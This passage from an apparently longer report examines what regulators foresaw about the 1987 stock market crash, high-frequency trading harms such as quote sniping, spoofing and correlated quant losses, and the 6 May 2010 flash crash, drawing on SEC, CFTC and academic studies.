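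*Regulatory Perspectives on Stock Index Trading*, a speech Cox gave at a Columbia University conference in June 1987, covered the same subject. Cox said that exceptional trading days had exceptional causes, which were so far "not new, uncontrolled or threatening". That looks bad after the October crash, but he was more careful than the quotation suggests. In the same speech he said that regulators could not assure people that program trading was harmless until they had investigated it, and he complained about how long it took to find out who had traded what. His mistake was to look for the danger in average volatility, because a feedback loop that starts only after a large fall barely affects the average until the day it happens.

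Regulators did act on a related problem. Four times a year, on what traders called "triple witching" days, index futures and options expired together, and arbitrageurs closing their positions placed large numbers of orders in the last minutes of trading. From September 1986 the exchange, at the SEC's request, collected these orders half an hour early and published any imbalance. In June 1987 the main contracts switched to settling at the morning's opening prices. The worst price swings on those days subsided. Because this danger arose on known dates, it was much easier to identify and address.

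### The speech of 6 October

In his first public speech as SEC chairman, *The Impact of Derivative Index Trading on the Securities Markets*, David Ruder (1987) spoke mostly about the benefits of index futures and about expiry days. Near the end he described a fear that he attributed to "some commentators".

Bad economic news drives futures well below share prices. Arbitrageurs and index funds respond by selling large blocks of shares. Share prices fall far enough that portfolio insurers have to sell futures, which pushes futures down again, and the cycle repeats. Falling prices also trigger investors' stop-loss orders and force those who bought with borrowed money to sell. Eventually the market collapses.

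Ruder said the SEC was considering how to respond to this "melt-down" scenario. He favoured a halt in all the linked markets, perhaps for 30 minutes to an hour, so that the exchange could publish the imbalance of orders and buyers could come forward. The New York exchange was studying the question. It already had the power to stop trading on its own floor, but had no rule for when to do so.

The SEC's staff had evidently considered the scenario earlier, because the footnote to this passage cites page 21 of their March 1987 report. The warning was much more specific than the general unease about speculation that is common in booms. It named the strategies in order and described how each would set off the next. It gave no figure for how much insurers would have to sell or how much the market could buy, and no indication of how likely the collapse was. It also did not predict that the exchange's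 computers would jam and break the link between the two markets.

The GAO collected the serious reasons experts gave for doubting the cascade. Bargain hunters would buy shares once they became cheap. Once futures fell far enough below shares, selling futures would be an expensive way to hedge, and funds would stop doing it. Different programmes would react at different prices, so they would not all sell together. A rule against selling borrowed shares in a falling market would also hold back some arbitrageurs.

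On the day of the crash, portfolio insurers kept selling futures at a steep discount, and some switched to selling shares. Bargain hunters were slow to buy because, as the Task Force explained, they needed time to gather information and judge a price, while formula sellers needed almost none. The doubters were right that buyers would eventually come, but they had not allowed for this difference in speed.

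### Did the cascade happen?

The official inquiries disagreed about the cause. The Task Force held that bad news started the fall and that a few institutions, selling without regard to price, made it violent. Ruder (1988) told a Senate committee in *Concerning the October Market Break* that the SEC's staff had found no single cause. Portfolio insurance, arbitrage and other program selling made up 14.7 per cent of the exchange's volume on 19 October. Between one and two o'clock, portfolio insurers and arbitrageurs accounted for more than 40 per cent of trading in the shares of the S&P 500. The staff called program selling a significant factor in speeding up and deepening the decline.

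The CFTC's *Final Report on Stock Index Futures and Cash Market Activity* (1988) used trading data from the two agencies' joint survey and came to the opposite view. Its staff observed that index arbitrage was only about 6 per cent of the exchange's volume on 19 October, compared with more than 13 per cent on 14 October, when prices fell far less. Arbitrage dwindled after two o'clock on the 19th, just before the worst of the fall. The insurers' heaviest selling of futures did not coincide with the steepest drops in futures prices. Above all, prices stayed down, whereas one would expect a rebound if mechanical selling had pushed shares below what investors thought they were worth. A week later, the Dow fell 157 points in a day without any reported arbitrage, leaving it only 55 points above its Black Monday close. The staff concluded that the cause was "a massive change in investors' perceptions".

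The CFTC staff noted that program selling other than arbitrage, which they described as unrelated to futures, came to nearly 52 million shares, far more than arbitrage. But the SEC's breakdown for the same day shows 39.9 million shares sold by portfolio insurers and 11.8 million sold in other programs, which adds up to almost the same number. Most of the selling that the staff cited against the cascade theory therefore came from portfolio insurance, one of the two strategies in the theory, which weakens their argument.

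The timing argument is much stronger. Nearly three-fifths of Monday's fall came in the last hour and a quarter, after arbitrage had largely stopped, so the loop cannot have been running as Ruder described it in his speech. The SEC's own staff attributed the final plunge mainly to panic and a lack of buyers. The Task Force argued that futures prices far below share prices acted as a "billboard" announcing further falls and scared buyers away. That is plausible, but it is a different mechanism from the cascade and harder to measure.

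The lack of a rebound is good evidence that shares had been too expensive, which the Task Force also believed. The falls in foreign markets are further evidence. London's main index lost almost 22 per cent over two days, although index futures were much less common outside the United States. This evidence does not show whether the insurers turned a fall that might have taken weeks into one that took hours. Most likely, a large fall was coming anyway, the loop made it faster and deeper until about two o'clock on Monday, and jammed computers and frightened buyers caused the rest.

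Each agency's conclusion suited the market it supervised, and the two disagreed in the same way about the smaller fall of October 1989. People compared the rival studies to *Rashomon*, the Japanese film in which witnesses contradict each other about a crime. SEC commissioner Grundfest (1988), in a reading list titled *October 19*, suggested the film hero Zatoichi, a blind samurai, instead.

### The first circuit breakers

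On Tuesday 20 October the market came closer to breaking down than it had on Monday. The exchange barred firms from using DOT for arbitrage on their own account, and futures, cut off from shares, fell 27 per cent between 10.00 and 12.15. Rumours spread that a clearinghouse, the body that guarantees trades, might fail. The Chicago Mercantile Exchange then suspended its S&P 500 futures. The Dow rose 125 points in the next 45 minutes, then lost almost 100 in the half hour after futures reopened. This pattern suggests that the suspension helped share prices, but it was not the only influence. Companies were announcing plans to buy back their own shares, and the Federal Reserve had promised that morning to supply money to the financial system.

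The Task Force recommended circuit breakers: price limits and trading halts agreed in advance and coordinated across shares, futures and options. A pause would give firms time to settle their debts and check that everybody was solvent, and it would let buyers see how many shares were on offer. It would also show funds that they could not sell without limit. A halt can trap people who need to sell, but the Task Force argued that trading had halted in October anyway, when systems jammed and dealers stopped trading, and that planned halts were better.

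Planning matters because even a rumour of a halt can frighten people into selling. On Monday the Dow lost about 100 points after reports spread that the exchange might close. Phelan had resolved to keep it open whatever happened, and he did. Afterwards the New York and Chicago exchanges jointly adopted circuit breakers, the predecessors of those in use today.

### The same arithmetic as 1929

In the crash of 1929, too, falling prices forced people to sell. Many investors had bought on margin, paying part of the price and borrowing the rest from a broker. Suppose a customer holds $1,000 of shares, bought with $250 of their own money and a $750 loan, and the broker requires the customer's stake to be at least a quarter of the shares' value. If the shares fall 10 per cent, to $900, the customer still owes $750, so the stake is $150, which is enough for only $600 of shares. Unless the customer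 adds cash, the broker sells $300 worth.

This is the insured fund's formula, with the customer's stake in place of the gap, the loan in place of the floor, and a multiple of four instead of three. Stop-loss orders, which brokers also held in 1929, are a cruder version of the same thing, and a portfolio insurance programme amounts to many of them set at lower and lower prices.

The 1987 crash was a known kind of harm, but faster and larger. In 1929 the Dow fell 12.8 per cent on 28 October and 11.7 per cent the next day, about 23 per cent in all. In 1987 it fell nearly as much in a single day. The sellers were fewer and larger than in 1929, and futures let them sell more quickly.

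There is a good argument that part of what happened in 1987 was new. After the crash of 1929, Congress gave the Federal Reserve power to limit how much people borrowed to buy shares. That safeguard could not stop portfolio insurers because they did not need to borrow, and lenders had no record of their obligation to sell. But this report judges whether a risk is new by its chain of causes, and the chain in which falling prices force sales that lower prices further was more than half a century old.

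The SEC had reached the third level of foresight by 6 October at the latest, and probably by March. It had described the mechanism but had not estimated the size of the danger or put a rule in force against it. The Federal Reserve told the GAO that it had contingency plans for a market disaster, and its quick promise of money on 20 October probably kept the crisis from getting worse. The regulators and exchanges had no joint plan for the linked markets.

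Thirteen days was too short a time to write and adopt a rule for several exchanges, but estimating how much portfolio insurers might sell would have been easier. *Stock Index Futures and Stock Market Activity in October 1987* reports that 16 firms, identified from the CFTC's own records of large traders, handled almost all customer arbitrage and portfolio hedging in the middle of that month. A regulator could have asked the four portfolio insurers among them how much money they managed, taken 20 per cent of the total, and compared the result with the specialists' $3 billion. Some traders evidently made a rough version of this calculation. On Friday 16 October, according to the Task Force, aggressive trading firms could see that the insurers were behind with their selling, and they sold first in the hope of buying back more cheaply on Monday.

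## What harms did high-frequency trading bring, and who had warned of them before May 2010?

By 2009 high-frequency firms accounted for half or more of American share trading, according to estimates the SEC had gathered. Critics accused them of exploiting slower investors, placing fake orders and making the market fragile. The evidence supports some of these accusations much better than others, and most of it appeared after the flash crash of May 2010.

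### Slicing, quoting and racing

An institution that wants to sell a million shares usually uses an execution algorithm, a program that splits a large order into small pieces and spreads them over time and several trading venues. It does roughly what a floor broker did when working an order. One common type sells a fixed proportion of market volume. Set at 10 per cent, it sells 1,000 shares in a minute when total volume is 10,000, and 10,000 shares when it is 100,000. This hides the order well on an ordinary day, but in a panic volume rises because people are selling, so the program sells faster too.

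Many high-frequency firms are market makers that quote the same share on many venues at once. In 2009 those venues included ten exchanges, five electronic networks that displayed prices much as exchanges did, and about 32 dark pools, which are private systems that match orders without showing them to the public. Many exchanges pay a small rebate to the firm that posted a waiting order and charge a fee to the trader who takes it. With a rebate of 0.25 cents a share, a firm that buys 1,000 shares at $20.00 and sells them at $20.00 makes $5 in rebates.

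Speed matters because prices go out of date. Suppose index futures jump in Chicago, and a share offered at $20.02 in New York is now worth $20.05. The market maker that posted the offer tries to cancel it while other firms try to buy. The exchange's computer handles messages in order of arrival, so if a buy order arrives before the cancellation, the market maker loses 3 cents a share. Traders call the old offer a stale quote and the purchase sniping. To avoid such losses, market makers revise their quotes constantly, and some cancel 90 per cent or more of their orders.

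Firms pay a great deal to be first. Exchanges rent them space for servers beside the matching computer, an arrangement called co-location. Exchanges also sell private data feeds that deliver prices sooner than the public feed, which has to collect prices from every exchange before sending them out. In January 2010 the SEC understood that this extra step took less than 10 milliseconds on average. In a sample from 2015 and 2016, subscribers to the public feed saw a new price about 1.1 milliseconds after the event, according to *Engineered Simultaneity* (2026). Subscribers to private feeds saw it within tens of microseconds (millionths of a second).

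### Who pays for the race?

For years nobody could measure how much fast traders made in this way, because ordinary market data record completed trades but not attempts that came too late. Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021), in *Quantifying the high-frequency trading "arms race"*, used 2.2 billion messages, including failed attempts, that the London Stock Exchange had exchanged with its users over 43 trading days in 2015. They counted a race whenever at least two participants went for the same quote at almost the same moment and some succeeded while others failed.

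The average share in the FTSE 100, the index of Britain's largest listed companies, had 537 races a day, or about one a minute. The winner typically beat the first loser by 5 to 10 microseconds. Races made up about 22 per cent of trading volume, and six firms won 82 per cent of them. A race was worth about £2 on average, and the winner lost money in a fifth of races.

Other investors pay these sums through wider spreads, which market makers quote to cover the losses they expect from sniping. The researchers put the cost at about half a basis point (a basis point is a hundredth of one per cent), or about 50p on a £10,000 purchase. The average cost of the spread was about three basis points, so ending the races would make trading about 17 per cent cheaper. They estimated that the races were worth about £60 million a year in Britain and, by extrapolation, about $5 billion a year in the world's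 share markets.

The worldwide figure is based on nine weeks of data from one exchange, and under other assumptions the same method gives anything from $2.3 billion to $8.4 billion. It is still the best evidence that the harm was real, and it shows that the harm was too small for most savers to notice. Evidence from dark pools, many of which take their prices from the public exchanges, also suggests that the harm was real but small. *Engineered Simultaneity* reports that high-frequency traders were on the profitable side of 96 to 99 per cent of dark-pool trades at stale prices, but an earlier estimate for British dark pools put the potential profit from stale prices at only about £4.2 million a year.

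Stale prices are an old problem, and Nasdaq's small-order system probably filled orders at them in 1989. The rule that the first order to arrive trades first comes from the trading floor, but nobody on a floor could gain by arriving a millionth of a second sooner. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) compares the modern contest for speed to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party's sensible choice leaves them all worse off. Any firm that stops buying faster equipment loses the races, so they all keep buying and none gets ahead for long.

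Exchanges could end the contest for speed by collecting orders for a fraction of a second and matching them together at one price. In its 2010 concept release, the SEC asked whether exchanges could do this once a second. It also described how a firm with faster data could profit from stale prices, but it did not estimate the cost. That description puts the SEC at the third level of foresight for this harm.

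### Orders meant to be cancelled

Spoofing means placing orders one intends to cancel, to mislead other traders about supply or demand. For example, a trader who wants to buy at a low price might post an offer to sell 20,000 shares just above the best price. Other people conclude that a big seller has arrived and lower their prices. The trader then buys from them and cancels the offer.

Traders can bluff in this way without a fast computer. Suppose a trader posts a small order to buy 100 shares at $20.05 when the best bid is $20.00. A dealer elsewhere has promised to match the best displayed bid, so the trader sells that dealer 5,000 shares at $20.05 and makes an extra $250. In its 2010 release, the SEC cited the case of the trader Terrance Yoshikawa as an example of similar conduct. The SEC had upheld disciplinary action against him by the NASD, the dealers' own regulator, in April 2006.

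A program can spoof all day, placing false orders and withdrawing them before anybody trades with them. In 2011 the futures trader Michael Coscia used a program that placed a small order on one side of the market and large orders on the other, then cancelled the large ones within a fraction of a second. He made about $1.4 million in roughly three months. In 2015 a Chicago jury convicted him in the first criminal trial under a ban on spoofing that Congress had added to the commodities law in 2010. A judge sentenced him to three years in prison.

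Spoofing was already known, but it had become faster, and it became more profitable once other people's programs were reading the order book and reacting to it. The SEC already had a general ban on manipulation in share trading, but detection was weak. At the Senate hearing of October 2009, the chairman asked whether a trader who suspected manipulation had any duty to report it, and none of the witnesses knew of one. Peter Driscoll, who traded for a large bank, said that if he reported his suspicions he would never get off the phone with the SEC.

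### The week the models lost together

The third charge was that many firms with similar programs might all lose money at once. This had already happened to quantitative hedge funds, which also trade by algorithm, but more slowly. These funds use statistical models to pick shares. They buy those that look cheap and sell short those that look expensive, which means selling borrowed shares in the hope of buying them back for less. Because they hold equal amounts of both groups, a rise or fall in the whole market should affect them little.

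From 6 to 9 August 2007, some of the most successful of these funds reported record losses. Khandani and Lo (2007) proposed in *What Happened to the Quants in August 2007?* that one large fund or bank trading desk had sold its portfolio quickly, perhaps because its lenders demanded cash. Other funds held many of the same shares, so the sale cost them money and pushed them to sell too.

Borrowing made this much worse. An imaginary fund with $100 million of capital that has bought $400 million of shares and sold another $400 million short has leverage of eight to one. If the shares it owns fall by 1 per cent and those it has sold short rise by 1 per cent, it loses $8 million. Its positions still total $800 million, but its capital is down to $92 million. To get back to eight to one, it has to cut its positions by $64 million by selling some of the falling shares and buying back some of the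 rising ones. Those trades cause further losses for any fund with the same positions.

Khandani and Lo simulated a simple strategy of this type with the same leverage, and it lost about 25 per cent in three days. *WARNING* (2010), a paper on the limits of mathematical models in finance, calculated that such a loss would happen once in 6.4 billion years on the usual assumption that returns follow a bell curve. A better conclusion is that the assumption was wrong. Past returns gave very little information about how many other funds held the same shares and how much they had borrowed.

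In a follow-up, Khandani and Lo (2011) found signs of a first burst of selling on 1 August, between 10.45 and 11.30 am, and a longer one on 6 August, from the opening until 1.00 pm. They also concluded that market makers temporarily withdrew money starting on 8 August. A high-frequency market-making strategy they simulated lost heavily that week, which would explain the withdrawal. They inferred all this from prices and simulations because they could not see the funds' own accounts, but no rival explanation fits the timing as well.

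The same mechanism operated in 1929 and 1987, but in 2007 it was hardly visible from outside. The Standard & Poor's 500 index rose on each of the first three days, so a regulator who watched only the index would have seen a rising market.

### Cheaper trading and thinner order books

Computers also made trading cheaper. The best-known study is by Terrence Hendershott, Charles Jones and Albert Menkveld, published in 2011. In 2003 the New York Stock Exchange began updating its published quotes by computer, which suited algorithmic trading. It started with some shares and added the others over several months, so the researchers could compare shares that had switched with shares that had not. Algorithmic trading narrowed spreads and made quotes more informative, mostly for large companies, with little sign of a benefit for small ones.

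A 2010 study by Tarun Chordia, Richard Roll and Avanidhar Subrahmanyam, which the SEC cited, compared trading in New York-listed shares in 1993–2000 and 2001–2008. The average spread that investors actually paid on small trades fell from 10.2 cents to 2.2 cents, but the average number of shares waiting at the best price also fell, from 11,130 to 2,797. Somebody selling 500 shares was clearly better off. Spreads on larger trades also fell a great deal, but an order to sell 10,000 shares at once was more likely to push the price down.

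High-frequency firms were not solely responsible for these changes, because decimal prices arrived in 2001, at the start of the second period. Aquilina and colleagues note that most of the fall in trading costs seems to have come between the mid-1990s and the mid-2000s, before these firms dominated the market.

Ibikunle, Moews and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Driven Measures of High-Frequency Trading*, trained a statistical model on Nasdaq records from 2009 that identified high-frequency traders, then used it to estimate their activity in 8,314 American shares from 2010 to 2023. Spreads were 28 per cent lower where high-frequency firms supplied one standard deviation more liquidity by posting quotes, and 38 per cent higher where they took one standard deviation more by trading against other people's quotes (a standard deviation is a typical-sized difference). The researchers warn against reading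 these numbers as precise effects, since firms choose where to trade. The difference between supplying and taking liquidity explains how earlier studies of high-frequency trading as a whole could reach opposite conclusions.

The British government's Foresight project, which brought together academics from many countries, published *The Future of Computer Trading in Financial Markets* in 2012. It found no direct evidence that high-frequency trading had made prices more volatile, and judged that computer trading had generally improved liquidity and cut costs. It also concluded that self-reinforcing loops between programs could cause serious instability in certain circumstances. These findings are compatible because average volatility is a poor guide to rare loops, as it was when Charles Cox relied on it in 1987.

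### Senator Kaufman's questions

The most persistent warnings before May 2010 came from Ted Kaufman, a Democratic senator from Delaware who had trained as an engineer. He came to high-frequency trading by asking why the SEC would not restore a rule, dropped in 2007, that had stopped short sellers from selling while a share's price was falling. He concluded that the reason was that high-frequency firms did not want to reprogram their computers.

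On 21 August 2009 Kaufman wrote to the SEC's chairman, Mary Schapiro, to ask for a comprehensive review of the share markets. His letter was mainly about fairness. He argued that the SEC's rules had put liquidity ahead of fair treatment for all investors, and he asked the agency to measure the costs and benefits of the changes.

He went further in his Senate speeches that September. On 14 September, as he recalled in *Unusual Market Activity* (Kaufman 2010), he asked whether the new market makers would keep quoting in another financial shock or "simply shut off the machines and walk away". He also asked whether they might sell as prices fell and make the fall worse. On 23 September he asked whether high-frequency trading posed a systemic risk, meaning a danger to the whole market, and warned that firms in a hurry might skip the checks that stop a faulty algorithm from sending bad orders.

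Kaufman's question of 14 September identified the loss of market makers as the danger almost eight months before the flash crash. But he was asking about it rather than predicting it, and he had many other complaints, including dark pools, short selling and payments to brokers for customers' orders. Some of his evidence was also poor. He told the Senate hearing that, according to one executive, the money in high-frequency trading could quintuple within a year. Driscoll replied that the executive had been talking about a decade and had admitted having no facts to support the claim.

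### The hearing of 28 October 2009

The Senate Banking Committee's *Dark Pools, Flash Orders, High-Frequency Trading, and Other Market Structure Issues* (2010) is the printed record of the subcommittee hearing. Kaufman spoke first and gave three reasons for concern, starting with systemic risk. He said that when markets develop too fast and without effective regulation, a breakdown can trigger a disaster.

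The industry's witnesses were reassuring. William O'Brien, who ran the trading network Direct Edge, called the market "fundamentally fair and sound". Robert Gasser, head of the brokerage firm ITG, said that American trading systems had stayed remarkably stable through the previous autumn's turmoil. Senator Bob Corker then asked whether anybody there had a problem with high-frequency trading, because he wanted to "move that one off the table". Christopher Nagy of the broker TD Ameritrade answered that the large number of orders and cancellations strained the systems that carry prices, and that small investors shared the cost.

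James Brigagliano, who co-led the SEC's trading division, gave a more careful answer. He said the agency would be concerned if fast traders set off price moves to benefit positions they already held, worsened price swings within the day, or traded ahead of pension funds. After the flash crash, WatersTechnology's *High-Frequency Trading Special Report* said his comments had seemed "a little melodramatic" at the time. But they were mostly about manipulation and unfairness, and he did not describe a collapse.

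Brigagliano was as reassuring as the industry about the stability of the whole system. He wrote in his prepared statement that a network of linked markets was safer than a single exchange, because trading could move elsewhere if one market failed. The San Francisco earthquake of 1989 had shown that this was true of a power cut, but it is much less true of a wave of selling, because arbitrage spreads falling prices from one linked market to the others.

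The witnesses did agree on one danger, which the industry called naked access. Some brokers let customers send orders straight to an exchange under the broker's name, without any automatic checks. Daniel Mathisson of Credit Suisse said this raised issues of systemic risk, and Gasser worried that an innocent typing error could move the market. The SEC proposed its market access rule less than three months later.

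### What the SEC asked in January 2010

The SEC's concept release of January 2010 had a passage headed "Systemic Risks", two paragraphs long, at the end of its discussion of high-frequency trading. It raised these points:

1. Did high-speed systems and their enormous message traffic threaten the operations of exchanges?
2. Many firms might use similar or connected strategies. If these lost money at the same time, the firms could get into financial trouble and prices could swing widely. The SEC added that the trouble could spread to the brokers and banks that lent to them.
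3. Did these firms instead make the market sounder by supplying liquidity in difficult conditions?
4. Did the experience of 2008 show that systemic risk was "appropriately minimized"? If not, what else should the SEC do? One suggestion was to make all such firms register as brokers and join the industry's self-regulatory body.
5. Did existing regulation deal adequately with these firms and their strategies?

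The second point very closely describes the events of August 2007, although the passage does not mention them or Khandani and Lo. This point puts the SEC at the third level of foresight for simultaneous losses, but the SEC only asked questions about the other points.

The fourth point depended on a favourable view of how markets had performed in the financial crisis. The SEC noted that "from an operational standpoint, the equity markets performed well" in autumn 2008, when volume and volatility reached records. Average daily volume in New York-listed shares had more than doubled, from 3.4 billion in 2007 to 7.1 billion in October 2008, and people could generally trade at the prices on their screens. Paredes (2010), one of the SEC's five commissioners, made this argument more strongly in *Statement at Open Meeting Regarding Concept Release on Equity Market Structure*. He said that any analysis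 should begin by recognising that American markets had "performed extremely well".

The calm trading of 2008 was reasonable evidence about how markets would handle a long crisis, but weak evidence about a brief one. Prices fell over weeks, and people broadly knew why, so buyers had time to decide what shares were worth. The crisis did not test what would happen if prices dropped within minutes for no obvious reason, and high-frequency trading was still developing then. Later research by Ibikunle and colleagues supports the distinction. They found that high-frequency firms kept supplying liquidity during the COVID-19 crisis, and suggested that the fragility seen in brief episodes need not appear in long ones.

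The passage also left out several things that the SEC had good reason to consider. It did not mention index futures or the CFTC, although Ruder's speech of October 1987 had described selling that spread from futures to shares. The SEC considered here only the danger from firms that traded their own money, and not from the execution algorithms that pension and mutual funds used for large orders. It also assumed that firms would cause trouble by losing money, but a market maker can stop quoting without having lost any. The SEC had raised that possibility earlier in the release, in its question about phantom liquidity, but did not connect it with a market-wide collapse.

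The passage also did not address what should happen when a single stock had no buyers left. The market-wide circuit breakers introduced after the 1987 crash would not halt trading in just one company. A week after the flash crash, Kaufman wrote that the exchanges themselves admitted nobody had thought of putting system-wide circuit breakers in place.

The SEC lacked the data to estimate the size of these risks. Its trade records did not show the exact time of a trade or the customer. In 1990, after the SEC had struggled to reconstruct the crashes of 1987 and 1989, Congress gave it the power to collect information from large traders. The SEC proposed rules to do so in 1991 and 1994 but adopted neither. On 20 November 2009 Kaufman wrote to Schapiro that the agency was "blind to high frequency operations" and should act at once. She replied that a proposal would come in January. The SEC issued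 it on 14 April 2010, three weeks before the flash crash.

The SEC therefore depended on the industry to answer its questions. The chief executive of BATS urged high-frequency firms to send letters on common themes, and predicted that critics would struggle for lack of hard evidence. Kaufman's staff read nearly a hundred letters from brokers, exchanges and trading firms, most of whom asked the SEC to leave the markets alone. The Security Traders Association wrote to the SEC in the week before the crash that the share markets were "functioning properly".

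## What happened on 6 May 2010, and which parts of it were new?

On the morning of 6 May 2010, investors were selling shares because they feared Greece might not repay its debts. The cost of insuring Greek government bonds against default rose during the day. CFTC and SEC staff described the market's losses up to about 2.30 pm as "significant, but not extraordinary". The Dow then fell several hundred points within minutes. At its lowest it was nearly 1,000 points, or about 9 per cent, below the previous day's close. It finished down 348 points.

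### From 2.32 to 3.08

The staffs of the two agencies published a full reconstruction on 1 October 2010. It drew partly on an early version of *The Flash Crash* (2017) by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues.

At 2.32 pm New York time, a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion in total. The E-mini is a future on the Standard & Poor's 500 index that trades entirely by computer in Chicago. The company owned shares and wanted protection against a further fall. The staffs did not name it, but the media identified it as Waddell & Reed, according to Euromoney's *Securities trading*.

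The company's execution algorithm tried to sell, each minute, 9 per cent of the number of contracts traded in the previous minute. It had no minimum price and no minimum duration. Gary Gensler, the chairman of the CFTC, testified on 20 May that investors chose an algorithm with a few clicks on a drop-down menu, which let them set a time limit and a maximum share of volume.

High-frequency traders were among the first buyers. They rarely hold more than a few thousand contracts, so from about 2.41 they sold some 2,000 in three minutes, competing with the program for buyers. Between 2.45.13 and 2.45.27 they traded more than 27,000 contracts, about half of all trading, but their net holdings rose by only about 200. They were mostly passing the same contracts to each other, which the staffs compared to a game of hot potato.

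By 2:45:28 p.m., the remaining buy orders covered fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1 per cent of the number at the start of the day. The program had sold about 35,000 contracts. At that moment the Chicago Mercantile Exchange's computer stopped E-mini trading for five seconds.

The exchange had a safeguard called Stop Logic, which suspended trading if the next trade would set off a run of stop-loss orders and move the E-mini more than six index points. People could send, change or cancel orders during the pause, but nobody could trade until an auction restarted the market. Stop Logic had interrupted the E-mini several times in autumn 2008, in what the staff considered similar conditions. On 6 May prices steadied when trading resumed, and then rose. The timing suggests that the pause caused the recovery, because the program was still selling, but one case cannot prove it.

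Arbitrage had meanwhile spread the selling to New York, to the shares in the index and to SPY, a fund that holds those shares and trades like a share. Many individual shares kept falling for several minutes after the futures had started to recover. By 3.08 pm the E-mini was nearly back to its earlier price, and most shares had recovered too.

### How a fixed share of volume speeds up

A program that sells a fixed percentage of trading volume can increase that volume by selling. Suppose other people trade 10,000 contracts a minute, and a program set at 9 per cent sells 900 in the next minute. If the buyers keep their contracts, the program's sales will level off at a little under 1,000 a minute. But if high-frequency firms buy the contracts, and each contract changes hands five more times before somebody keeps it, every contract the program sells adds six to the volume.

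| Minute | Program sells | Volume from those contracts | Total volume |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 10,000 |
| 2 | 900 | 5,400 | 15,400 |
| 3 | 1,386 | 8,316 | 18,316 |
| 4 | 1,648 | 9,888 | 19,888 |
| 5 | 1,790 | 10,740 | 20,740 |

The program ends up selling almost 2,000 contracts a minute, about twice as many as before, although the number of people who want to own them has not grown. Each contract it sells leads it to sell another 0.54 in the following minute (9 per cent of six trades), so the rate levels off. If each contract traded twelve times, that figure would be 1.08, and the program would keep speeding up until it had nothing left to sell.

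On 6 May the program sold about 2,700 contracts a minute before the pause. It finished at about 2.51, so it must have sold the remaining 40,000 at roughly 7,000 a minute. The same company had earlier taken more than five hours to sell a similar quantity, combining manual trading with algorithms that took account of price and time as well as volume.

### Shares at a cent

About 86 per cent of securities stayed within 10 per cent of their 2.40 pm price, and the other 14 per cent fell further. Shares in Accenture, a consulting firm, fell from about $40 to one cent and then recovered, and shares in the auction house Sotheby's briefly traded at $100,000 each.

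These prices came from stub quotes, which market makers posted as placeholders. When the SEC (2010) announced new rules to ban them that November, it gave a bid of one cent and an offer of $100,000 as examples. On a normal day nobody traded at such prices, because orders at better prices were filled first.

On 6 May many of the better-priced orders had gone. Trading firms had set their systems to pause after an unusual price move so that staff could check the data, and some firms then stayed out of the market. Wholesale firms usually fill small investors' orders from their own holdings, but that afternoon they sent many of them to the exchanges. Small investors' market orders therefore reached the order books when the fewest bids remained.

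Differences between the exchanges may have made the problem worse. The New York Stock Exchange slowed trading in a share after a sharp move to let more buyers arrive, but orders could meanwhile go to other exchanges. Shortly before 2.40, two exchanges also stopped sending orders to NYSE Arca, an electronic exchange that listed almost all exchange-traded funds. The rules let them bypass any exchange that repeatedly took more than a second to respond.

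The staff initially offered both points as hypotheses, and noted that some people thought the New York slowdown had helped. Exchange-traded funds made up about 70 per cent of the securities that fell by 60 per cent or more. Losing contact with NYSE Arca may help explain this, but so may another of the staff's suggestions, that market makers withdrew from these funds because they could no longer hedge them.

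More than 20,000 trades, in over 300 securities, took place between 2.40 and 3.00 p.m. at prices at least 60 per cent away from their 2.40 level. The exchanges cancelled nearly 21,000 trades as erroneous, according to PLANSPONSOR's *Regulators Release Flash Crash Probe Report* (2010). Trades that fell just short of the 60 per cent cut-off stood. An investor whose $40 shares sold for $16 got them back, while one whose shares sold for $17 lost $23 a share.

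### Was the large seller to blame?

On the day the full report came out, Schapiro and Gensler (2010) said in *Statement by SEC Chairman Schapiro and CFTC Chairman Gensler* that it "identifies what happened". CME Group, which owns the futures exchange, objected that the sale was a legitimate hedge, that the mood of the market had turned well before it, and that 75,000 contracts were only 1.3 per cent of the 5.7 million traded that day and less than 9 per cent of the volume while the program ran. Several market participants told Euromoney that the sale was not the cause. Chilton (2010), a CFTC commissioner, argued in *Crash Cart* that there was "no one culprit", and pointed to the bad news from Europe and the shortage of buyers by mid-afternoon.

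CME Group's percentages make the sale look smaller than it was, because much of the volume came from the same contracts changing hands repeatedly. A more useful comparison is with the gap between what longer-term investors sold and what they bought. Kirilenko and colleagues put that gap at 33,944 contracts between 2.32 and the pause, and the program sold about 35,000 in the same period. Without the program, longer-term investors' sales and purchases would have been nearly equal, although some of the buyers probably bought only because the price had dropped.

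But the program sold its other 40,000 contracts faster, and prices rose as it did. The size and pace of the sale therefore cannot explain the fall without the shortage of buyers. The data firm Nanex went further and argued that the program never sold into waiting bids, but only posted offers for others to take. But Albert Menkveld and Bart Yueshen studied the program's orders and found that about half were market orders. The sale probably triggered the fall, and it did so much damage because the market had been losing buyers all afternoon.

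### What the fast traders did

Kirilenko and colleagues had a record of every E-mini trade from 3 to 6 May, with the account on each side and the time to the nearest second. More than 15,000 accounts traded. The researchers identified those that acted as middlemen in the three days before the crash. On average, these accounts' position at the end of the day was no more than 5 per cent of what they had traded, and they stayed close to that position throughout the day. The researchers labelled the 16 busiest as High Frequency Traders and the others, about 190 on an average day, as Market Makers. Each account kept its label on 6 May however it traded, so the researchers could see whether its behaviour had changed.

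The High Frequency Traders' combined position never exceeded about 4,000 contracts on any of the four days, and the Market Makers' never exceeded 1,500, both small compared with a sale of 75,000. Most of the surplus went instead to accounts that the researchers called Opportunistic Traders. Many of these were probably arbitrageurs, who could hold more futures because they were selling shares at the same time.

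The researchers then compared each group's changes in holdings with changes in price, second by second. On ordinary days the High Frequency Traders tended to buy as the price rose and sell as it fell, and to reverse those trades within about ten seconds. Just before the best bid dropped, they made 55 per cent of the sales into waiting bids, compared with 34 per cent of such sales overall. Their pattern did not change significantly during the crash. The Market Makers normally bought as the price fell, but their pattern changed during the crash.

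These findings suggest that the fastest firms did not panic but traded as they did every day, which added to the fall in a market with one huge seller and few buyers. The staffs had also concluded that high-frequency trading did not cause the crash but may have made it worse, according to the Congressional Research Service's summary of their report. This agreement is not independent confirmation, because the staffs had used the researchers' early draft, and all four researchers had worked for the CFTC as employees or contractors.

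The data also leave out orders that never traded, so they cannot show whether fast firms cancelled their bids as prices fell. The SEC had raised that possibility four months earlier when it asked about phantom liquidity. The High Frequency Traders' share of volume fell from 34 to 29 per cent on 6 May, but they traded more contracts than usual because total volume more than doubled. These figures do not show how many bids these traders left in the order book.

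### Could anyone have seen it coming that afternoon?

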